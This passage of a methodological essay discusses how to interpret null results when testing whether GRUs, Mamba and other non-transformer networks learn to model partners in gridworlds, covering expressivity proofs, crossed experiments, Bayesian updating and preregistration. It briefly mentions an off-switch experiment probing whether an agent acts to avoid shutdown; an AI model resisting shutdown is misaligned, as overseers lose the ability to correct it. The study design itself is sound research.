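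The models for a first matched test of theory of mind already exist. Paulo and colleagues paired their Mamba with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. But transformers of about that size failed the painted-cup task of Steele and colleagues, so a failure by Mamba would reveal little about its architecture. The models of Michaelov and colleagues are even better matched, but they have at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. An informative null result would need a larger version of that experiment, in which the transformer passes the belief stories in all four conditions and a Mamba or RWKV trained on the same text to a similar loss does not.

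## When the architecture itself is the limit

If the gridworld group's GRU still ignores its partner after all the other checks, while transformers with the same control score adapt to theirs, the architecture could be responsible in three ways. An expressive limit means that no setting of the network's weights can perform the computation the task needs. A training limit means that suitable weights exist but training rarely finds them. A scale limit means that training finds them only with more data or a larger network than the group used.

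A cost limit is no evidence against the architecture-general claim. A training limit counts against it, and more strongly the rarer the successes are. RetNet's two successful runs ruled out an expressive limit on in-context learning but left a training limit. An expressive limit would refute the claim as worded if the property needs the missing computation, although a defender could fairly reply that such a network was never capable enough.

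### Proofs that a network cannot do something

A proof of an expressive limit has to cover every setting of the weights, so it relies on a property that the architecture forces on all of them. The simplest case is a network without memory. Suppose an agent sees an object go into one of four boxes and has to fetch it ten steps later, when the closed boxes all look alike. A memoryless network gets the same input in all four cases, so it responds in the same way and finds the object at most a quarter of the time. The memoryless baseline in the Overcooked experiment had this limit. An agent can get around it only by keeping the information in the world, for example by walking to the right box at once and waiting there.

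A similar argument works for a memory of fixed size. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied models that carry forward a fixed-size state, a class that includes GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models. The model reads a random string of L letters and then has to repeat it. If the state can take S different values, the model can give at most S different answers after it finishes reading. An alphabet of D letters allows D^L strings, so the error rate is at least

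1 − S/D^L.

The proof assumes that all strings are equally likely. It holds regardless of how many weights the model has or how long it spends on each letter. A two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings, if they fit in its context window, because its memory grows with the input.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved a less obvious limit. Their central example is following five objects through a series of swaps. A state-space model updates its state by

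h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,

and popular versions restrict the matrix A_t. In a model called S4 it is the same at every step. In Mamba it is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. Because of these restrictions, a circuit with a fixed number of layers can calculate the final state directly, however long the input is, without working through the steps in order. The same is true of transformers. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰, and most of them believe that following five objects through arbitrary swaps lies outside it. An ordinary recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which blocks the shortcut, and a single layer can solve the problem at any length.

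The proof assumes that the network's depth stays fixed as the input grows and that its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length. It also depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which contains the five-object problem. With four objects or fewer, the possible rearrangements form a solvable group, and *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) cites a proof that tracking these stays within TC⁰. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent that follows an object among four boxes.

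### Why a short episode may escape the limit

An expressive limit may also depend on how the agent learns that an object has moved. If it sees the object go into box 3, it can overwrite its old record and keep the new one until the next move. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* that a two-layer state-space model can do this kind of tracking on inputs of any length.

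If the agent instead sees someone swap two closed boxes, the object's new location depends on its old one, and an even number of swaps returns it to where it started. Sarrof and colleagues proved that Mamba, with finite precision, cannot distinguish odd from even counts in sequences of arbitrary length. Mamba's multipliers are never negative, and when the same input repeats, its activations converge instead of alternating. A gridworld designer could switch from one version of the task to the other without noticing that the change matters for Mamba.

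Both proofs concern inputs without a maximum length. Jiang trained small Mamba models on the odd-or-even task with strings of 40 symbols, and a probe could read the answer from the last layer almost perfectly, so the impossibility result evidently does not limit them at that length. On strings up to three times as long, recurrent networks performed best, followed by state-space models and then transformers.

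Depth also affects how long a sequence can be before a limit begins to matter. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer with 4⌈log₂ L⌉ + 5 layers can track any system with finitely many states over L steps. That means 29 layers for 64 steps, and only four more each time the length doubles. Small gridworld transformers have fewer layers than this, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, but many tasks are much easier than the hardest cases it covers. For example, an episode of 100 steps may include only three or four moves of the object.

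The copying limit is even less likely to affect a short episode. A GRU with 128 hidden units, each stored as a 32-bit number, can hold at most 4,096 bits in its state. That is enough for about 870 random letters, so the proof does not rule out copying anything shorter.

### Weights that exist but that training misses

The experiments of Jelassi and colleagues show that a model can fall far short of what a proof allows. A random string of 300 letters would fit into fewer than fifty 32-bit numbers, but an LSTM with about 40 million parameters learned to copy only shorter strings. Mamba learned to copy strings of that length, but the best fixed-memory model needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers. Mamba was therefore limited by the number of examples it needed. The LSTM may have needed more examples too, or training may have been unable to find a solution, but its state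 had enough room for the string.

Researchers can show that suitable weights exist by setting them by hand. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM with three hidden units that recognises a run of a's followed by equally many b's, whatever the length. They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with at most 21 of each letter. The best trained network handled strings with up to 72 of each letter and failed at 73. More runs would probably not have helped, because the usual training objectives did not favour the perfect weights. For example, standard penalties on large weights gave the imperfect network a better score. That network would still be good enough for a gridworld agent that only had to count to 50.

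*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that a diagonal state-space model with one layer cannot track three objects through rearrangements, and gives weights with which two layers can do so at any sequence length. But training on sequences of up to 60 steps never produced a two-layer model that could handle 100 steps, in 27 combinations of settings with three seeds each. When training started close to the handmade weights, the model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times longer than those in training.

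The same experiments show how easily a training failure can be mistaken for a limit on what an architecture can express. None of the networks that Shakerinava and colleagues tried, including a plain recurrent network, learned a version of the five-object task well enough to reach 100 steps. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, a one-layer recurrent network learned it. The second test was easier in one respect, because the network did not have to handle sequences much longer than those it had trained on. Someone who knew only the first result might have concluded that the recurrent network failed for the same reason as Mamba.

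Poor tuning can have the same effect. In associative recall, a model reads pairs of symbols and then has to recall the partner of each symbol it is shown. Earlier researchers had concluded that recurrent models needed a hidden state about as large as the sequence was long. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did more than 3,000 runs with more closely spaced learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates but almost perfectly in a narrow band that the earlier search could miss. It also solved the task on sequences much longer than its hidden size. A well-tuned Mamba could do the task with only one layer, which a transformer could not. However, *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that in its own code, pure state-space models were remarkably insensitive to the learning rate, while some hybrids were sensitive.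 The narrow band may therefore be partly due to a particular implementation.

### Non-transformers are not one kind of network

Non-transformer networks lack self-attention, but they can differ greatly in what they can compute. The table compares what each kind can compute on inputs of any length, given suitable weights. Its last column assumes the conjecture about TC⁰.

| Network | Count without an upper bound | Follow two boxes through swaps | Follow five objects through swaps |
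|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | No | Yes | Yes |
| LSTM | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | Yes | No | No |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes, but hard to learn | No |

On the five-object task, Mamba is more like a transformer than a GRU. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that some newer recurrent networks with linear updates, such as RWKV-7, can do kinds of tracking that S4 and Mamba cannot, because their updates mix the numbers in the state.

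Even the GRU and the LSTM differ in how well they count, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that a GRU's hidden values stay between −1 and 1, so it cannot keep adding to a counter. They trained both networks on the same a's-and-b's task with up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM remained accurate up to 256, while the GRU began accepting strings with one b too many at 39. An agent that times its partner's pauses only has to count to about ten, and it can tolerate a small error.

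Which design works better can also depend on the partner's behaviour. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) argues that exactly tracking a hidden state that changes randomly requires a nonlinear update to rescale the probabilities after each observation. If the partner's speed stays fixed throughout the episode, an agent can add up the evidence for "fast" and "slow" as log-odds, which a linear update can do. A state-space model might therefore track a partner well if its speed is fixed but badly if its speed changes randomly.

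A null result from a GRU is little evidence about Mamba, or vice versa, unless the researchers have traced the failure to something the two architectures share. Both have a fixed-size memory, for example, so if one failed because it ran out of memory, the other might fail for the same reason.

### Does a small GRU have enough memory?

Suppose an object is in one of 4 boxes and each of 3 agents has a belief about which one. Each belief takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to represent, so the three beliefs take 6 bits. Each agent also has a belief about what each of the other two believes. That adds 6 beliefs, or 12 bits, for a total of 18 bits.

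Each further level of nesting adds twice as many beliefs as the one before. Four levels take 6 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 90 bits, so a GRU with 128 units would have room even if each unit reliably stored only one bit. Units can usually store more than that. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) found that recurrent networks of every type tested could store about one real number per hidden unit. If the agent kept a probability for each box, each belief would take three numbers, because the fourth follows from the other three, so the 9 beliefs in the first two levels would take 27 numbers.

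A network with enough room to store the beliefs may still be unable to update them. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved that GRUs can imitate any finite-state machine, but they did not show that 128 units are enough for this one. Their construction for a simple recurrent network uses a separate hidden unit for each pairing of a state with an input symbol, and eighteen bits allow 262,144 combinations of beliefs.

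Fortunately, the agent can update each belief separately. A GRU calculates each hidden value as

h_t = z_t h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) c_t,

where c_t is a proposed new value and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 1 the unit keeps its old value, and when it is near 0 the unit takes the new one. If an earlier layer signals who saw the object move, nine groups of four units could each hold one belief and replace it only when the relevant agent was watching. That would use 36 of the 128 units. A GRU of this size is therefore unlikely to fail for want of memory, though it could still fail to learn these updates or to work out who saw what.

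The estimate changes if the agent doesn't know in advance what it will need. Jelassi and colleagues asked models to find a short sequence in a longer string and report what came next. Fixed-memory models handled strings much longer than those in training when they saw the short sequence first, but did poorly on longer strings when they saw it last, because they would have had to store everything. An agent that learns only at the end which of a hundred objects its partner wants has the same problem as in the second case. It has to remember which of four boxes the partner believes each object is in, which takes 200 bits.

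### Blaming the architecture without a proof

There is no proof that a GRU cannot estimate a partner's speed, so the gridworld group would need experimental evidence to attribute the failure to the architecture. It should start with the matched transformer control, then train larger GRUs for longer to check whether a GRU can learn to do this with more parameters and training.

Next, the group could train a GRU of the same size to imitate the handwritten program that adapts to its partner. If the GRU succeeds, including with partners it did not train on, the architecture can represent the behavior. The group could then continue training that GRU with the ordinary reward. If it keeps adapting, training probably caused the earlier failures. If it gradually stops, either the reward gives it too little incentive to adapt or the learning algorithm is unstable, and the architecture is a less likely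 cause. If the GRU fails to imitate the program, that is weaker evidence about the architecture, because imitation also depends on training.

The most persuasive evidence would be a small change to the suspected component that restores the ability. In Shakerinava and colleagues' tests, Mamba failed the odd-or-even task at long lengths, but a version that allowed negative multipliers succeeded at 1,000 steps. Merrill and colleagues made S4's matrix A_t depend on the input, and a single layer then learned the five-object task. The gridworld group could give its GRU attention over its own earlier hidden states, and give a second GRU an equally large addition without access to those states. If only the first begins to adapt, and its advantage grows as the useful evidence lies further in the past, the group can reasonably attribute the original failure to the GRU's limited access to the past.

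## Working from a null result to its most likely cause

A failed prediction doesn't by itself show which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. In the 1840s, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers then found Neptune, so the error was in the list of planets rather than in Newton's theory of gravity. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. As Gershman (2019) recounts, many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but the error this time was in Newton's theory, and general relativity eventually accounted for the orbit without an extra planet.

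The gridworld group's GRU did not model its partner, and the cause may be its architecture, its capability, its environment or the test. (The cause could also be bad luck, which more runs can address, or the learning algorithm, which the group can vary separately.) To tell the four main causes apart, the group needs experiments whose results depend on which one is responsible.

### A crossed experiment

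A crossed experiment tries every combination of the suspected factors. The group would train GRUs and transformers to two levels of capability, say control scores of 55 and 85 on the easier tasks, in a poor and a rich environment, which makes eight combinations. In the rich environment, a program that adapts to its partner delivers 1 parcel more than one that follows a simple cue, but only 0.1 more in the poor one. As a positive control, the group would also put its handwritten adapting program through the same test in both environments.

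Running each combination twenty times takes 160 runs, which is feasible for agents this small. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their Overcooked agent on a single GPU for 15 million steps.

Changing one factor at a time would take fewer runs but could mislead the group when factors interact. Suppose GRUs adapt to their partners in 0 of 20 runs in the poor environment and 15 of 20 in the rich one, while transformers do so in 10 and 16. A group that used only the poor environment would attribute the failure to the GRU, and a group that used only the rich one would see almost no difference. With both, the group can see that GRUs need a stronger incentive. But detecting that the gap between architectures changes from one environment to the other takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average gap of the same size.

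The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Cause of the original null | GRUs that adapt | Transformers that adapt | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | None | None | Fails |
| Too little capability | Capable ones, in both environments | Capable ones, in both environments | Passes |
| Poor environment | All those in the rich environment | All those in the rich environment | Passes |
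| Both of these together | Capable ones in the rich environment | Capable ones in the rich environment | Passes |
| Architecture | None | At least the capable ones in the rich environment | Passes |
| GRUs need a richer environment | Capable ones in the rich environment | Capable ones, in both environments | Passes |
| GRUs need more capability | Capable ones, in both environments | All, in both environments | Passes |

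Real results will be success rates rather than all or none, so the group should look for the closest pattern.

Every row predicts that a weak GRU in the poor environment will fail, so the original result could not identify the cause. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, make the same point about theories of consciousness, that an experiment can decide between two theories only where they make opposed predictions. The last two rows are compatible with the architecture-general claim, since GRUs acquire the property in both.

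If the control passes and all eight combinations fail, the group has learned little about GRUs in particular. Both environments may be too poor, or a control score of 85 may be too low. But if the group has good reason to think neither is true, the result still counts against the architecture-general claim, because that claim covers transformers too.

Explaining why the agent doesn't press the off-switch button requires a separate crossed experiment, in which the environments differ in how much reward the agent protects by pressing it. This experiment is needed because a board that gives a high reward for modelling a partner may still give the agent no reason to avoid shutdown.

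### A worked update

The group can often reach a conclusion without testing every combination. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.25 that the architecture caused the null result, 0.35 for capability, 0.25 for the environment and 0.15 for the test. It then trains a transformer to the same low control score in the same poor environment, runs the positive control, and retrains the GRU in the rich environment.

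Each result multiplies a cause's probability by how likely that result was if the cause was responsible (the figure in brackets). Dividing by the total makes the four probabilities add up to 1 again. For the architecture, the first step is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The four products add up to 0.7575, so the new probability is 0.075/0.7575, or about 0.10.

| Result | Architecture | Capability | Environment | Test |
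|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Matched transformer also fails | 0.10 (0.3) | 0.42 (0.9) | 0.30 (0.9) | 0.19 (0.95) |
| Positive control passes | 0.12 (0.95) | 0.50 (0.95) | 0.36 (0.95) | 0.02 (0.1) |
| GRU succeeds in the rich environment | 0.02 (0.05) | 0.16 (0.1) | 0.81 (0.7) | 0.00 (0.05) |
| Or: GRU fails in the rich environment | 0.16 (0.95) | 0.65 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.3) | 0.03 (0.95) |

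The transformer's failure counts against the architecture explanation, because a transformer should have done better if the GRU's design was the problem. The control then nearly rules out the test as the cause. If the GRU succeeds after retraining, the poor environment is the likely cause, with a probability of 0.81, and the group has a GRU that models its partner.

If the GRU fails again, the most likely cause is a lack of capability, with a probability of 0.65. The probability that the architecture is the cause rises only from 0.12 to 0.16, because a weak agent would probably fail in the rich environment too. To make a case against the architecture, the group would need to test more capable agents. Suppose GRUs with a control score of 85 also fail in the rich environment (a result with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95 under the four causes, in the table's order), and transformers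 with the same score succeed there (0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05). The first result would raise the architecture's probability to 0.31, and the second would raise it to 0.66. After five experiments, the architecture would be the most likely cause, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance that the cause was something else.

### How far the verdict depends on the numbers

All these figures are invented, so the group should try others. Someone who distrusts GRUs might start with probabilities of 0.55 for the architecture, 0.20 for capability, 0.15 for the environment and 0.10 for the test. If the GRU succeeds in the rich environment, this person still ends up at 0.78 for the environment. If it fails, they end up at 0.43 for the architecture and 0.44 for capability, which leaves the two about equally likely. So a successful retraining would largely settle the question even for people who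 started with very different estimates, but a failed one would not.

The final probabilities also depend on the bracketed figures. A rich environment may be easier to learn in. If a weak agent has a 0.4 chance of succeeding there, rather than 0.1, the final probability that the environment is the cause drops from 0.81 to 0.55, and the probability for capability rises to 0.44. The group can check for this by measuring the agent's control score again after retraining. In the branch where retraining fails, if careless tuning gave the transformer a 0.6 chance of failing for unrelated reasons, the final probability for the architecture would be 0.28 instead of 0.16.

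The calculation also assumes a single cause. Suppose the group adds a fifth hypothesis, that the agent was too weak *and* the environment too poor, gives it a starting probability of 0.2, and shrinks the others in proportion. Under this hypothesis, each of the three results in the failing branch has a probability of 0.95. Its final probability is 0.34, and that of capability alone falls from 0.65 to 0.43.

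*The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) raises a deeper philosophical objection, that the standard Bayesian way of dividing blame between a theory and its supporting assumptions begs the question against anyone who thinks no division is justified. An update of this kind does shift the dispute from the verdict to the numbers behind it. I think that is still progress, because the group can estimate several of those numbers by experiment. For example, it can measure how often well-tuned transformers succeed at a given control score, but it can't measure a general suspicion of GRUs that way.

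### Which experiment to run first

If the probabilities in brackets don't depend on the results of the other experiments, the order of the three experiments doesn't affect the final probabilities. It can greatly affect how much work is needed, because an early result may make a later experiment unnecessary.

According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that researchers who simply want to learn about something should compare experiments by the information they expect to gain. Their uncertainty is measured here as entropy, which Cullen and colleagues used to measure neutrality. The entropy of the group's four starting probabilities is 1.94 bits. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines the information gained as the drop in entropy once the result is known. Since nobody knows the result beforehand, the experimenter averages the gain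 over the possible results, weighting each by its probability.

The positive control has an 82 percent chance of passing, which would leave 1.67 bits of uncertainty, and an 18 percent chance of failing, which would leave 1.17 bits. The weighted average is 1.58 bits, so the expected gain is 0.36 bits. The next table lists the expected gain for the other experiments, along with invented costs. Its last column includes only information about whether the architecture caused the null result.

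| Experiment | Cost in days | Expected bits about the cause | Expected bits about the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the positive control | 1 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Retrain the GRU in a rich environment | 4 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Train a matched transformer | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The group should run the control first because it needs the fewest resources and is the most informative about the cause. If the control fails, the probability of a faulty test rises to 0.76, and the group should repair the test before training anything else. If the control passes, retraining the GRU is the better next step for a group that wants to know why its agent failed.

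A group that cares only about the architecture should choose its experiments differently, because testing a transformer is by far the most informative experiment for that question. Once the control has passed, it is slightly more informative than retraining even per day of work. *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022) warns that choosing each experiment only for its expected information may do little to save time and resources, so the group should include these in the comparison from the start and recalculate after each result.

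### Agreeing on the criteria beforehand

A defender of the architecture-general claim can answer any null result by asking for another test, and a sceptic can answer any positive result by suggesting another simple cue the agent might be following. Each reply is sometimes correct, but if both sides can choose their replies after seeing the results, no result can count against either of them.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before the experiments begin, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any departures (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). Exploratory work doesn't need such a plan because its purpose is to find hypotheses to test later (*Preregistering NLP Research*, 2021). The gridworld group's first five runs were exploratory.

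Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much freedom researchers have without a plan. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none, or the reverse. The expense of human experiments discourages such searching, but another run with an AI agent can cost pennies. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot runs. This advice suits gridworld studies, where researchers may have tried a dozen boards before the one they describe.

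Researchers can prove that their plan came before the results by testing it on something that didn't exist when they wrote it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its protocol on 14 existing models and registered it on 25 March 2026, then ran its confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, Grok 4.20. The gridworld group could register its analysis, then generate new board layouts and random seeds to apply it to.

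For a null result, the most important part of the plan is the checks that the experiment must pass whether or not the hypothesis is true. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, call these checks "outcome-neutral" and give positive controls as an example. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. About 60 percent of Registered Reports contain null results, roughly five times the rate in ordinary articles. This may be partly because researchers choose the format for riskier hypotheses.

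Two recent standards for reporting AI evaluations call for similar commitments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether a public plan existed before the developers built the evaluation.

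A defender and a sceptic might sign the following agreement before the group trains 20 GRUs and 20 transformers in the rich environment, all with a control score of about 85.

| Result | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails, or fewer than 10 transformers adapt | No conclusion about GRUs |
| The control passes, at least 10 transformers adapt and no GRU does | Evidence against the architecture-general claim |
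| The same, but 1 or 2 GRUs adapt | Undecided; train 20 more GRUs |
| The same, but at least 3 GRUs adapt, and they still do on a board where the simple cue misleads | GRUs can model a partner; compare the success rates |

With a false-positive rate of 0.02, three or more false positives in 20 runs would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The agreement should also let either side propose a new excuse after the results are in, but the excuse should change the interpretation only if a new experiment supports it. Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's orbit met that standard, because he could say where to look for the planet he proposed.

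Neuroscientists have tried this on a much larger scale. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of two rival theories agreed on pass and fail criteria before neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of the 655 electrodes there picked up this pattern. The same analysis found it at 10 electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it.

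Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which also failed to appear. But only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas relevant to the prediction, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that such limited sampling might explain the result. The gridworld group's controls should show which of these two kinds of null result the group has.

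Even so, the two sides did not agree on a verdict, although they had agreed on the criteria. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige judge that an insensitive method cannot explain the workspace null, but they note that the consortium declined to name a winner and that supporters of workspace theory published their own reading. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) suggests that this is typical. Of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, about 34 percent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, and none said that the results favoured their opponent. They advised writing down every prediction and agreement at the start. Another consciousness project, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, goes further by having the theorists register their predictions,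 which the researchers will then compare using a Bayesian analysis. The gridworld group could do the same by asking each side to fill in the bracketed probabilities before the first run.

### How to word the conclusion

Researchers often overstate null results. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles on animal behaviour and cognition. Of the 44 titles that mentioned a non-significant result, 84 percent presented it as the absence of an effect. According to one title, for example, marmosets evaluate how people treat each other but Japanese monkeys do not. In the results sections, 41 percent used such wording. Hedging with "suggests" only partly helps, because the word doesn't show readers how weak the evidence is. Farrar and colleagues recommend formal measures such as equivalence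 tests and Bayes factors, which are a form of likelihood ratio.

The gridworld group could choose among these conclusions.

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "This test was uninformative." | The positive control failed, or the group never ran one |
| "We did not detect partner modelling in this agent." | The control passed, and the group reports the test's sensitivity and the number of runs |
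| "Agents of this kind learn to model their partner in fewer than 16 percent of runs in this environment (95 percent confidence)." | 20 independent null results and a sensitivity of about 0.9 |
| "The environment probably gave the agent too little reason to model its partner." | The same kind of agent succeeds in a richer environment at the same control score |
| "The agent was probably not capable enough." | Matched transformers also fail, and more capable GRUs succeed in the same environment |
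| "GRUs learned to model their partner less often than equally capable transformers." | The same environment, equal effort in tuning, and enough runs to separate the two success rates |
| "This is evidence against the architecture-general claim." | The control passed, the environment clearly rewards partner modelling, most transformers succeed at this control score, larger GRUs trained for longer still fail, and the group fixed its criteria in advance |

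None of these conditions would justify saying that GRUs cannot model other agents, because that claim would require a proof. Similarly, if pressing the button in the off-switch experiment would not have raised the agent's reward, the group should report that its environment did not test for self-preservation.

The strongest wording should come with a likelihood ratio. One publisher's *Registered report guidelines* ask researchers who use Bayes factors to keep collecting data until the evidence favours one hypothesis by at least 6 to 1, or until they reach a preset limit. A null from the capable agent with a good test, described earlier, has a ratio of only about 3.6, and more runs of the same kind might never raise it above 5. A second null from an independent case, such as an LSTM in a different game, would raise the combined ratio to about 13.

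A null result is also more useful to others when the researchers identify its cause. In *Position*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers should publish more negative results, and they give a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues as a famous example. Bengio's paper analysed why recurrent networks were so hard to train and traced the problem to vanishing gradients, training signals that fade as they pass back through many steps. Karl and colleagues observe that preregistration has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves so fast. Full peer review of a plan can add months, which is a long time for an experiment on small agents, but the gridworld group could write and time-stamp its own plan in an afternoon.
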